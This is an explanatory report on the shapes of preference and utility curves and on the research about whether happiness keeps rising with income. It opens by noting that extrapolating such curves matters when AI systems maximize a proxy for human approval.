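# The shape of human preferences at extremes: what the evidence shows, and what it means for systems that maximize a measure of what people want

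## What is meant by the shape of a preference?

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. Many preferences concern amounts of something good, such as income, food or sleep. The shape of such a preference is how the good's value to a person changes as the amount grows from very little to very much. Usually each further unit adds less than the one before, a pattern known as diminishing returns. For example, a hundred dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Sometimes people reach a point where more adds nothing, and sometimes more makes things worse.

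Researchers know the shape of preferences best in the middle of the range, where most people live and most surveys and experiments take place, and know much less about the extremes. This gap hardly matters for everyday purposes, but it matters when a powerful process is set up to maximize a measure of what people want, because maximizing pushes toward the extremes. An AI system trained to win human approval is one example of such a process.

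### Utility functions and their shapes

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. This definition does not mention pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the separation of utility from pleasure to economists such as Vilfredo Pareto, who argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should settle for rankings.

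Some preferences have no utility function. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a utility function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* explains that no standard utility function can represent the preference of a person who gives one good absolute priority and would not trade even the smallest part of it for any amount of another good.

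A utility function, where one exists, may be measured on an ordinal or an interval scale. On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers matters, so the curve's shape has no meaning. For someone who always wants more income, for example, "income" and "the logarithm of income" represent the same preference. Shape is meaningful only on an interval scale, where differences can also be compared, as with temperatures in degrees Celsius. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to construct such a scale from choices between gambles. If a person is indifferent between a guaranteed income and an even chance of a lower or a higher one, the utility of the guaranteed income is halfway between the utilities of the other two. Surveys that ask people to rate their happiness or their lives on a numbered scale can also provide an interval scale, but only if the steps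 are of equal size.

Marginal utility is the value that one more unit adds, which is the slope of the utility curve. In *Income*, Layard and De Neve (2023) write well-being W as α log Y, where Y is household income adjusted for family size and α is a constant that researchers estimate from surveys. The slope is then α/Y, so an extra dollar adds ten times as much well-being for one person as for someone ten times richer.

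Six shapes come up often. On a linear curve, every unit adds the same amount. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same amount, and there is no upper limit. A bounded curve also keeps rising, but ever more slowly, and it never passes a fixed limit. On all three curves, more is always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this property monotone.

The other shapes break that rule somewhere. A curve may show satiation, going flat after a point so that more is no better and no worse. A single-peaked curve has a best amount, as with sugar in coffee, and going past it makes the person worse off. A stepped curve has a threshold at which value changes abruptly. For a tenant facing eviction, for example, the dollar that completes the rent is worth far more than the dollars just before or after it.

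### Choosing, feeling and judging

People use the word "preference" for what they choose, what they enjoy and what they think well of. Researchers measure these separately, and the results do not always agree.

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson even proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in people's choices, from "experienced utility", how pleasant or painful the outcome is to live through. Its example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives a painful shock when the toast comes out. Because the patient forgets the shock by the next morning, the two toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility. An observer who saw only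 the patient's choices would conclude that the shock did not matter.

A judgement about an experience is also distinct from the experience itself. Kahneman and colleagues report a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly selected half, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came just before, and the patients who had it rated the procedure better overall. If we added up discomfort moment by moment, the extra minute would make the procedure worse.

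Official statistics keep a similar distinction for life as a whole. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) separates life evaluation, a reflective assessment of one's life or some part of it, from affect, meaning a person's feelings, usually at a particular time. Experienced well-being is affect followed from moment to moment. (The OECD adds a further component, the sense that one's life is worthwhile and has meaning.)

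In familiar decisions, people's choices are a fair but imperfect guide to what they expect will make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave survey respondents hypothetical scenarios and asked both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. In one scenario, a job paying $80,000 a year left time for about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 but meant going to work at unusual hours. Across the scenarios, the two rankings usually matched. When they differed, they did so systematically, and respondents' predictions about things like their sense of purpose, control over their lives and social status helped to explain their choices.

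The measures can also have different shapes. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* describes Gallup data in which daily emotional well-being stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year, while life evaluation kept rising. Later studies dispute how general this flattening is. People may well keep choosing the better-paid job long after their daily mood has stopped responding to pay. A claim that "people want more income without limit" could therefore be true of choices but false of feelings, so it needs to be clear which is meant.

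### Three curves that agree in the middle

Suppose that value depends only on income, and let c be income as a multiple of an ordinary income, so c = 2 is double the ordinary income. We can compare three possible shapes. The logarithmic curve is ln c. The bounded curve is 2(1 − c^(−1/2)), which never exceeds 2. The capped curve is ln c up to c = 3 and flat from there on.

| Income (c) | Logarithmic | Bounded | Capped |
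|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.94 | 1.10 |

At c = 1, all three curves have the same value and slope. They are still close at double the ordinary income, but at a thousand times the ordinary income, the logarithmic curve's value is more than three times that of the bounded curve and more than six times that of the capped curve.

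The bounded curve belongs to the family of utility functions that economists use most. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, give the family as y^(1−ε)/(1−ε), where y is income, with ln y as the special case ε = 1. Marginal utility equals 1/y^ε, so ε sets how fast it falls. When ε = 1.5, the formula becomes −2y^(−1/2), and adding 2 gives the bounded curve without changing any difference between outcomes. Utility has a ceiling if ε is above 1 and not otherwise. Acland and Greenberg's average over 1,711 estimates of ε is 1.61, but this implies a ceiling only if the same ε holds at every income, however large, which the estimates cannot establish.

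No survey of people with fairly ordinary incomes, however large, could distinguish the logarithmic curve from the capped one, because the two are identical below c = 3. The logarithmic and bounded curves do differ in that range, but the difference is tiny compared with the noise. Layard and De Neve suggest, as a benchmark, that one unit of log income goes with 0.3 points of well-being on a scale from 0 to 10. At c = 2, that makes the gap between the curves about 0.03 points. Individual answers in the United States have a standard deviation of 1.55 points, and income accounts for less than 3% of their variance.

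With that much scatter, a researcher would need roughly 9,300 respondents at exactly double the ordinary income to bring the sampling error of their average down to half the gap. At c = 1.5 the number is about 72,000. Very large surveys can reach these numbers, but they are enough only if the researcher already knows the slope at c = 1. In practice the researcher has to estimate the slope from the same data, and a slightly different slope can make the two curves almost coincide. Small errors in reported income, or in how people use the scale, could also hide a gap of three hundredths of a point.

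### What counts as extreme

In this report, an outcome is extreme when it lies outside the range in which anyone has gathered data. Whether an outcome is extreme therefore depends on the data as well as on its size. An income ten times the ordinary is extreme relative to a survey that reached nobody that rich, even though many such people exist. Extreme outcomes are harder to recognize when several goods are involved, because the amount of each good may be ordinary even if nobody has observed the combination.

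King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), show how a model can mislead when it is applied far beyond the data. If a straight-line model implies that one more year of education raises annual income by $1,000, it also implies that fifty more years raise it by $50,000. The calculation is the same in both cases, and the usual margins of error do not guard against the mistake, because they assume that the line is the right model. A researcher applies an assumption such as linearity to all values, but in King and Zeng's words it is "verifiable only locally". Looking for a better-fitting model does not help either, since the three income curves all fit the data.

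King and Zeng also prove a limit on how much two models' predictions can differ. If the models agree at the centre of the data and their steepest slopes are L₁ and L₂, their predictions at a distance d from the centre can differ by at most (L₁ + L₂)d, so this limit grows with distance. The actual difference may be far smaller. For the logarithmic and bounded curves, the limit at c = 2 is 2, while the actual difference is 0.11. The proof assumes finite slopes, which rules out sudden steps. If a preference has a threshold just past the last observation, a model that fits perfectly up to that point can be badly wrong immediately after it.

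The choice of curve changes what one ought to do when the stakes are large. An even chance of c = 1 or c = 2 scores higher than a certain income of c = 1.25 on all three curves, by 0.35 to 0.22 on the logarithmic and capped curves and by 0.29 to 0.21 on the bounded one. An even chance of c = 1 or c = 1,000 scores higher than a certain c = 10 on the logarithmic curve (3.45 to 2.30), but lower on the bounded curve (0.97 to 1.37) and the capped curve (0.55 to 1.10). People whose everyday choices fit all three curves would therefore get opposite advice about the large gamble, depending on which curve an adviser used.

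A formula used in this way is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches for outcomes that score high on its measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) represents it by keeping only a top-scoring fraction of the options and shrinking that fraction. Under weak pressure, the search stays near c = 1, and the choice of curve as the proxy makes little difference. Under strong pressure, a process that maximizes the logarithmic curve will give up a lot to move from c = 10 to c = 1,000, because the move raises its score by 4.61. If the capped curve is the true one, the move gains nothing, and whatever the process gave up is a loss. This is a simple instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target.

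## Does happiness stop rising at high incomes?

Researchers largely agree that happiness rises with income at lower incomes, though with diminishing returns. After years of study, they still disagree about whether it stops rising at some higher income and, if so, at what level.

The main studies all plot happiness against the logarithm of income. On that scale, a logarithmic relationship appears as a straight line, a pattern called log-linear, and the line turns horizontal only if happiness stops rising with income. Plotted against plain dollars, the same relationship is a curve that seems to approach a plateau, and some readers have mistaken it for one.

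### The plateau at $75,000

The $75,000 plateau mentioned earlier comes from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a telephone survey that Gallup ran in 2008 and 2009. Interviewers asked whether people had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness or stress during a lot of the previous day, and whether they had smiled or laughed a lot. People could answer these questions only with yes or no. They also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10.

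The case for a plateau rests on the three highest income groups: $60,000 to $90,000, $90,000 to $120,000, and above $120,000. The middle group reported better moods than the group below it, but the top group reported no better moods than the middle one. Kahneman and Deaton reasoned that if the top two groups are equal, happiness must have stopped rising before $90,000. The famous figure of $75,000 is the midpoint of the $60,000 to $90,000 group, where they inferred that the rise ended.

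Their evidence for a plateau is stronger for worry and sadness than for positive feelings. The share of people reporting worry or sadness fell by 1.3 percentage points between the third-highest income group and the second-highest, but did not fall between the second-highest and the top group. Positive feelings rose by 0.8 points at the first step and 0.35 points at the second. The second rise narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but its margin of error runs from about zero to 0.7 points, so positive feelings could have kept rising almost as fast as before. The ladder score showed no sign of a plateau, rising by 0.23 at both steps.

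### A straight line from phone reports

In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth of the University of Pennsylvania challenged the claim that happiness plateaus, in his paper *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*. He had built a smartphone app that asked volunteers "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, by default three times a day. They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". The study used 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed US adults, whose median household income was $85,000.

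Average happiness rose almost linearly with log income. Killingsworth fitted separate slopes below and above $80,000 and got 0.109 and 0.110 standard deviations of happiness per unit of log income. At that slope, a doubling of income goes with a gain of about 0.08 standard deviations. Households on $20,000 and $60,000 differ in happiness by about as much as households on $60,000 and $180,000.

This design avoids some problems of the telephone survey, because people did not have to remember the previous day and averaging dozens of reports per person removes much of the noise. But the participants were volunteers with a median age of 33, and only 36% were men. Killingsworth replied that their incomes closely matched the US census, and that their life satisfaction rose with log income as it does in representative samples. This reasonably supports the general shape of the relationship between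 income and happiness, but it can't show that the few very rich volunteers were typical of very rich people.

The relationship between income and happiness also varies widely from person to person. Killingsworth estimated that the slope was more than four times as steep for people who rated money's importance one standard deviation above the mean as for people who rated it one standard deviation below.

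### Two patterns in one dataset

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and the three published a reanalysis of the phone data, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They suspected that the plateau was real but applied only to an unhappy minority.

They tested this with quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates the average happiness of people at each income, while a quantile regression estimates the happiness of people at a chosen rank within each income. Suppose we line up everyone in one income bracket from least to most happy and note the score of the person 15% of the way along. If we do the same in every bracket, a line through those scores shows how the 15th percentile of happiness changes with income. Each bracket contains different people, so the line does not track individuals as they get richer.

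At the 15th percentile of happiness, happiness rose by 1.90 points (on a 100-point scale) per unit of log income up to $100,000. Above that, the slope was 0.34, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The slope above $100,000 was also near zero at the 20th percentile, but by the 25th it was 1.12 and clearly positive. In the middle of the distribution, the slope was roughly the same above and below $100,000. At the 85th percentile, it was steeper above $100,000, which nobody had predicted.

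The flattening is better established than the acceleration. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a change of slope at the 15th percentile (P = 0.0002). The evidence is weaker at the 85th (P = 0.023), which was one of five percentiles tested. The two bends partly cancel in the average, which helps to explain why Killingsworth's line had looked so straight. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the unhappy stop gaining because money may do little for the miseries that remain, such as bereavement or clinical depression, but their data do not test this explanation.

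The reanalysis also explains why the 2010 study found a plateau for everyone. At high incomes, average scores were already 89% of the maximum for positive feelings and 81% for absence of worry and sadness. This created a ceiling effect: someone who goes from happy to very happy answers "yes" both times, so the improvement doesn't show up in the data. On the phone scale, by contrast, only 5.5% of answers were at the maximum. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the 2010 questions to a dementia test that most healthy people pass easily, which can measure how impaired a patient is but can't rank healthy people by ability. Kahneman and Deaton's questions could likewise distinguish unhappy people from everyone else, so their plateau is best read as a finding about unhappiness.

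All of these patterns are small. The correlation between log income and average happiness is 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1% of the variation in happiness between people. Median happiness is about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache.

### How the fitted curve moves the plateau

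Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study and adjusted it for inflation. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, instead estimated the threshold from the phone data. He tried each possible break between income brackets and kept the one with the smallest total squared error. It fell between the brackets centred on $175,000 and $250,000. Above it, happiness was flat, both on average and at all five percentiles of happiness he examined, including the highest.

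Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, showed that this plateau depends on another assumption. Let w be happiness, y income and τ (tau) the threshold. The earlier analyses fitted two unconnected lines:

w = α + β ln y, if y ≤ τ

w = γ + δ ln y, if y > τ

Here β and δ are the slopes below and above the threshold, and α and γ set the heights of the lines. Because the heights are independent, fitted happiness can jump at τ. Derlin and colleagues call this the jump specification. Their alternative, the kink specification, allows the slope to change but makes the lines meet:

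w = a + b ln y, if y ≤ τ

w = a + b ln y + c(ln y − ln τ), if y > τ

The extra term is zero at y = τ, so there is no jump there. The slope is b below the threshold and b + c above it, and a plateau means b + c is about zero.

With the break at $200,000, the jump model can fit part of the rise in happiness as a jump at the threshold, which makes happiness look level across the brackets above it. The kink model allows no jump, so it must fit those brackets with a line that connects to the one below $200,000. Its slope above $200,000 is 0.090, which is clearly positive and not significantly different from the slope below. Of the percentiles examined, only the 15th still shows a plateau.

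When Derlin and colleagues chose the income threshold for the change in slope by how well it fit the data, the best threshold moved to $500,000. Above it, the estimated slope is −0.276, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out zero. The change in slope is only weakly significant (p = 0.082), and that p-value slightly overstates the evidence because the researchers picked the threshold for its fit.

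Neither model is clearly right. The jump model fits slightly better, as it must with one more number to adjust. But it also implies that people just above $200,000 are noticeably happier than people just below, and there is no obvious reason they would be. Derlin and colleagues accept that the true curve probably has neither a single jump nor a single kink, and present their result as a demonstration of sensitivity rather than as proof for or against satiation.

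The underlying problem is that the data include few rich people. About 91% of the sample had incomes below $200,000, so the results above that level depend on roughly 3,000 people in three brackets. Only 1.2%, or about 400 people, earned more than $500,000. The app offered higher brackets, up to $100 million and beyond, but so few people chose them that the analysis pooled everyone above $500,000 and treated them all as earning $625,000.

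The slope above $500,000 therefore depends on the average happiness of a single group. That average is about 0.06 standard deviations below the fitted value at $500,000, with a standard error of about 0.05. The slope also depends on the arbitrary choice of $625,000 as the pooled group's typical income. If that income were $1 million, the same answers would give a slope of about −0.09 instead of −0.276.

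We can extend each fitted line far beyond the data to see how much the choice of model matters. The last column gives the change in happiness, in standard deviations, that each model implies as income rises from $500,000 to $10 million.

| Model | Slope above the threshold | Implied change, $500,000 to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Kink at $100,000 | 0.112 | +0.34 |
| Kink at $200,000 | 0.090 | +0.27 |
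| Jump at $200,000 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Kink at $300,000 | 0.021 | +0.06 |
| Kink at $500,000 | −0.276 | −0.83 |

All five models are fitted to data from the same 33,391 people and give similar predictions at ordinary incomes. At the highest incomes, their predictions range from a steady rise in happiness to a steep decline. That gap is larger than the difference of about 0.3 standard deviations that the log-linear pattern implies between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, the range most people know. The logarithmic and capped curves in the previous section were invented examples of this problem, and the real data here don't settle which kind of curve is right either.

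In an interview for Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023), Killingsworth said that the data were pretty good up to incomes of about $500,000 and that he strongly suspected happiness would "keep rising for a while" beyond that. He may be right, but his expectation is a judgement about which curve to extend beyond the data.

### Plateaus around the world

A much larger survey found plateaus in most of the world. Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, used Gallup interviews with more than 1.7 million people. They estimated that, worldwide, life evaluation stops rising with income at $95,000, positive feelings stop rising at $60,000, and negative feelings stop falling at $75,000.

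These figures are not directly comparable with the American ones. Ray describes them as household income in the Gallup article *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness*, but Jebb and colleagues first divided each household's income by the square root of the number of people in it. For a household of four, their $60,000 corresponds to $120,000 of actual income.

The satiation point for life evaluation, adjusted for local prices, ranged from $35,000 in Latin America and the Caribbean to $125,000 in Australia and New Zealand. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, a study published by the French statistics office, also found that the satiation point varied by country, from €30,000 for life satisfaction in France to €80,000 in the United States, where satiation was only partial. If people stopped gaining once they could afford a fixed set of goods, we would expect these figures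 to be closer together. The variation fits better with the idea that people's wants grow with the wealth around them, which Jebb and colleagues suggest is part of the explanation.

In some regions they also found turning points, where people with incomes above the satiation point rated their lives lower than people at it. The largest drop was in East Asia, from 7.04 to 6.61 on the ten-point ladder. In North America ratings fell from 7.98 to 7.79, and in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa there was no drop. A turning point would make the curve single-peaked, but Ray reports that the researchers suggested the drop may come from longer hours and heavier responsibilities rather than the money. If so, people would still prefer the higher income without the extra work.

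The plateaus in feelings have the same weakness as the 2010 result, because the World Poll also asked yes-or-no questions about emotions. In North America, positive feelings stopped rising at 88% of the maximum score. The plateau in life evaluation is harder to explain this way, because ladder scores were further below their maximum. That plateau also conflicts with Kahneman and Deaton, who found ladder scores still rising well above $120,000.

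Data on high incomes are thin here too. Only about 1% of the observations worldwide were above the satiation point for life evaluation, and in sub-Saharan Africa just 686 were. The estimates also depended on how flexible the fitted curve was. Jebb and colleagues used splines, smooth curves made of pieces joined at points called knots. More knots let a curve bend more freely, and when a curve seemed to be following noise, they refitted it with fewer. For negative feelings in Western Europe, going from six knots to four lowered the satiation point from $95,000 to $50,000.

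### People with millions

Some studies survey rich people directly. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, analysed two surveys of millionaires in 17 countries, with 2,129 and 2,026 respondents. In the first, people worth $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied with their lives than people worth $1.5 million to $2.9 million. Those worth $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied, and for those above $15 million the difference was only marginally significant. Average satisfaction across the wealth groups ranged from 5.79 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale. In the second survey, only people worth $10 million or more were happier than those worth $1 million to $1.9 million, and the difference was small.

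The results for income differed from those for wealth. In the first survey, people with personal incomes above $1 million were slightly less satisfied than those with incomes under $50,000, although only about 70 people earned that much. In the second, which asked about household income, no income group stood out.

The second survey also asked the millionaires how much more wealth would make them happier. Over a third said that no increase would raise their score by even one point. Those asked what it would take to reach a perfect ten most often said ten times their current wealth. People who already had $10 million named much the same multiples as people with $1 million.

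In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) compared the life satisfaction of 33,269 Americans at various income levels with that of two samples of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. The wealthy were substantially more satisfied than Americans earning over $500,000. The gap in satisfaction between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, low earners averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale and the wealthiest groups averaged close to 6.

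A difference that large is the best evidence so far against an early plateau in life satisfaction. If middle-income people were already near the top of the curve, richer people could not be so much more satisfied. The questions were nearly identical in all three samples. Killingsworth says only that the association continues and does not claim that money causes it.

Even so, the comparison does not settle the original dispute, which was about moment-to-moment feelings, because neither wealthy sample was asked about them. Life satisfaction and momentary feelings have a correlation of 0.61 in Killingsworth's phone data, but Kahneman and Deaton found that life evaluation rose steadily with income while reported emotions levelled off.

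The samples also differ in ways that could affect the gap. The larger wealthy group appears to be Donnelly and colleagues' first survey, which covered 17 countries and selected people by wealth. Its median personal income was between $100,000 and $150,000, so many of these millionaires would have had incomes well within the ordinary range. The smaller group matches a 1980s study of people on the Forbes list of the richest Americans, each worth more than $125 million. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) described the results as covering both millionaires and billionaires, but the data for the very top of the scale come from the 49 people in the smaller group.

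In the survey of millionaires, satisfaction differed by less than 0.2 points between groups whose wealth differed at least fivefold, but it differed by more than a point between middle-income Americans and the wealthy samples. Satisfaction may rise steeply up to the first few million and only slowly after that. Some of the gap could also come from differences in who took part or in how each group used the scale.

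### Different people or a change in one life?

All of these studies compare people at different incomes rather than following the same people as they get richer. Kahneman and Deaton wrote that their plateau did not imply that people would be indifferent to a raise from $100,000 to $150,000. They expected such a raise to bring pleasure, but thought that much of it would fade as people got used to the money.

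The comparison can also overstate how much income raises happiness, because happiness may itself raise income. Donnelly and colleagues cite research in which happier people were more likely to finish college, win promotion and earn more. Some third factor could also raise both income and happiness. In the phone data, people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link between the two. Money may well give people more control, but a temperament that makes people feel in control may also help them earn more.

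A flat curve could hide a benefit in the same way. If the best-paid jobs bring long hours and heavy responsibility, these could cancel out the pleasure that the money gives. Someone who received the same money without the job might then be a good deal happier, even at an income where the survey curve is flat. Studies of lottery wins and cash experiments come closer to testing this, because chance decides who gets the money.

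## How quickly does extra money lose its value?

Lotteries and cash experiments can isolate the effect of money itself, but they are less useful for measuring how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists usually estimate that from happiness surveys and people's choices.

### What lottery winners report

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared only people who had faced the same odds. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and birth year who owned the same number of tickets that month. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, so winners were less likely to rate their lives with the prize in mind.

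Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations (standard error 0.014), or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations. The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were positive but not distinguishable from zero. The gain in life satisfaction did not appear to fade over the years.

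Lindqvist and colleagues compared these effects with ordinary income differences by treating each prize as a 20-year income, so that $100,000 became about $6,000 a year. On that basis, lottery money raised life satisfaction about as much as expected from comparing richer and poorer Swedes. The effect on happiness and mental health was only about a third as large as expected from that comparison. So the survey curves for life satisfaction may roughly reflect the effect of money itself, while much of the link between income and mood probably has other causes.

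The study is much less informative about the shape of the curve. The median player could expect about $1.37 million of household income over the rest of their life. If value rises with the logarithm of lifetime income, the last dollar of a $400,000 prize is worth 77% as much as the first. If marginal utility falls with the square of income, a much more curved relationship, the figure is 60%. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish between these two curves. Leaving out prizes above $580,000 raised two of the four estimated effects, as diminishing returns would predict, but only slightly. Only eight respondents had won more than $1 million.

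One result suggests that surveys overstate how quickly extra money loses its value. Among the poorest third of players, lottery winnings improved well-being less than the steep survey curve at those incomes implied, while at middle and high incomes the lottery and survey estimates roughly agreed. The evidence for a mismatch is moderate (p-values from 0.012 to 0.064, depending on the outcome). If the mismatch is real, part of the steepness at low incomes comes from things that go with poverty, such as illness, rather than from the lack of money itself.

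The best-known lottery study, from 1978, compared 22 winners in Illinois, whose prizes averaged $1.18 million, with 22 neighbours and found no significant difference in happiness. Lindqvist and colleagues converted the result to an effect of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, almost the same as their own estimate for happiness. But with so few winners, the margin of error was wide enough to include a total gain of 0.7 standard deviations, a very large effect. The study is therefore poor evidence that big prizes have no effect on happiness.

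### Gifts of $10,000

If extra money loses value as people get richer, the same gift should do more for a poor person than for a rich one. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, could test this because two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each to spend within three months. According to Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness*, the researchers measured happiness by combining life satisfaction with the frequency of good and bad feelings. After the three months of spending, recipients were happier than a control group, and three months later they were still happier than they had been at the start.

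Recipients in the lower-income countries (Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) gained three times as much happiness as those in the higher-income ones. Pinker reports in *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* that within a country, people earning $10,000 a year gained twice as much as people earning $100,000.

Both comparisons support diminishing returns, but a twofold difference is surprisingly small. On a logarithmic curve, adding $10,000 to a year's income of $10,000 is worth about seven times as much as adding it to $100,000. If we count only income from the three months in which people spent the money, the ratio is still nearly five. A ratio of two would mean that money loses value much more slowly than the logarithm implies. But with 200 recipients spread over seven countries, the measured ratio is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion.

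Dwyer and Dunn detected benefits for people with household incomes up to $123,000. This threshold probably marks where the data become too thin to detect a gain, rather than where money stops helping, as some news coverage took it to mean. *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) reports that the estimated gain fell in a straight line as the logarithm of income rose. A straight line on which the gain halves between $10,000 and $100,000 does not reach zero until $1 million, and at $123,000 the gain would still be about nine-tenths of what it was at $100,000. Kaiser and Oswald add that some of the curvature could come from how people use happiness scales, a problem that affects all of these studies.

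The value of extra money also depends on what people can buy with it. UBC News' *Money buys happiness in different ways depending on where you live* describes a follow-up covering 3,225 of the recipients' purchases. Paying off debt and paying for housing brought less happiness in richer countries than in poorer ones. Gifts and time-saving services brought more. This is a plausible explanation for diminishing returns, since people who have already met their basic needs have to spend extra money on something else.

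### Larger cash trials disagree

The results of recent trials of cash payments do not fit a simple curve. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Miller, Rhodes and colleagues studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payments greatly reduced stress and improved access to food, but these gains were short-lived, and mental health was no better after the first year.

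Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *How effective is (more) money?*, randomly assigned 5,243 Americans in poverty to receive a single payment of $2,000, a single payment of $500, or no money during the COVID-19 pandemic. The median participant's household lived on about $1,000 a month. Both groups who got cash reported worse finances, health and psychological well-being than the group who got none, and outcomes did not differ between the two amounts. Social scientists and policymakers had predicted clear benefits, and larger ones from the larger payment. Jaroszewicz and colleagues think the money made people focus more on debts and bills that it was too small to cover. Some of the apparent harm may be due to differences in who answered the surveys, but they consider a meaningful benefit very unlikely.

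A German trial found the reverse. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) followed 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years and 1,580 who did not. General life satisfaction rose by 0.35 standard deviations and mental health by 0.31. Most of the overall improvement remained 18 months after the payments ended. Relative to the amount paid, the effect on life satisfaction was roughly twenty times the Swedish lottery estimate.

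The German recipients were better off than the American ones, and nearly all of them had jobs. Bohmann and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast runs counter to diminishing returns. Their explanation is that the German participants lived alone and controlled the whole payment, while each American payment went to a household of about three people. They also suggest that regular payments work better than windfalls, but the lottery data do not support this. Lindqvist and colleagues found clear gains only among winners paid a lump sum, not among those paid monthly.

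People in the German trial knew they were in a basic-income experiment, which may have influenced their answers. Disappointment in the control group is a less likely explanation for the result, because recipients' life satisfaction rose more than the control group's fell. But the trials differ in many ways, including health insurance, family size and timing, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of being richer. The one trial that varied the amount found no benefit from either payment, so it cannot show whether benefits shrink as payments grow.

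### One number for the whole curve

The ε in the first section, which sets how fast marginal utility falls, is called the elasticity of marginal utility and is often written η (eta). If η is 1.26, a 1% rise in income reduces the value of an extra dollar by about 1.26%. If one person has ten times the income of another, an extra dollar is worth 10^η times as much to the poorer person. That is 10 times as much when η is 1, 18 times when it is 1.26, and 41 times when it is 1.61.

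Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η from six large surveys of happiness and life satisfaction, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They used the same family of curves as Acland and Greenberg, shifted so that an income of 1 has a value of 0:

u(y) = (y^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

After allowing for age, education, employment and similar factors, they tested values of η from 0 to 3 to find which made the observed answers most likely. The six surveys gave estimates between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37).

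The close agreement across very different surveys is impressive, but it applies to the middle of the income range. Layard and colleagues left out the top and bottom 5% of observations by income, where they suspected errors in the income data and their plots showed no clear relationship between income and happiness. They also assumed that η is the same at every income.

Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, dispute that surveys show diminishing returns at all. They conclude that marginal utility is no lower at high incomes than at low ones, citing the 2023 reanalysis of the phone data, in which happiness kept rising at high incomes for most people and rose faster for the happiest. They appear to confuse the slope of happiness against income with its slope against the logarithm of income, which is what the reanalysis measured. Even a constant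 slope against log income means that each extra dollar brings less happiness than the one before. For an extra dollar to be worth as much at $500,000 as at $50,000, the slope against log income would have to be ten times as steep at the higher income.

### Why 1 is the dividing line

Value has a ceiling only if η is above 1. Each doubling of income adds 2^(1−η) times as much value as the one before. When η is 1, every doubling adds the same amount, and when η is below 1, each adds more than the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit. When η is above 1, the gains shrink by a constant proportion, and their sum is finite even over infinitely many doublings. In Layard and colleagues' formula, with income expressed as a multiple of an ordinary income, the total can never exceed 1/(η − 1).

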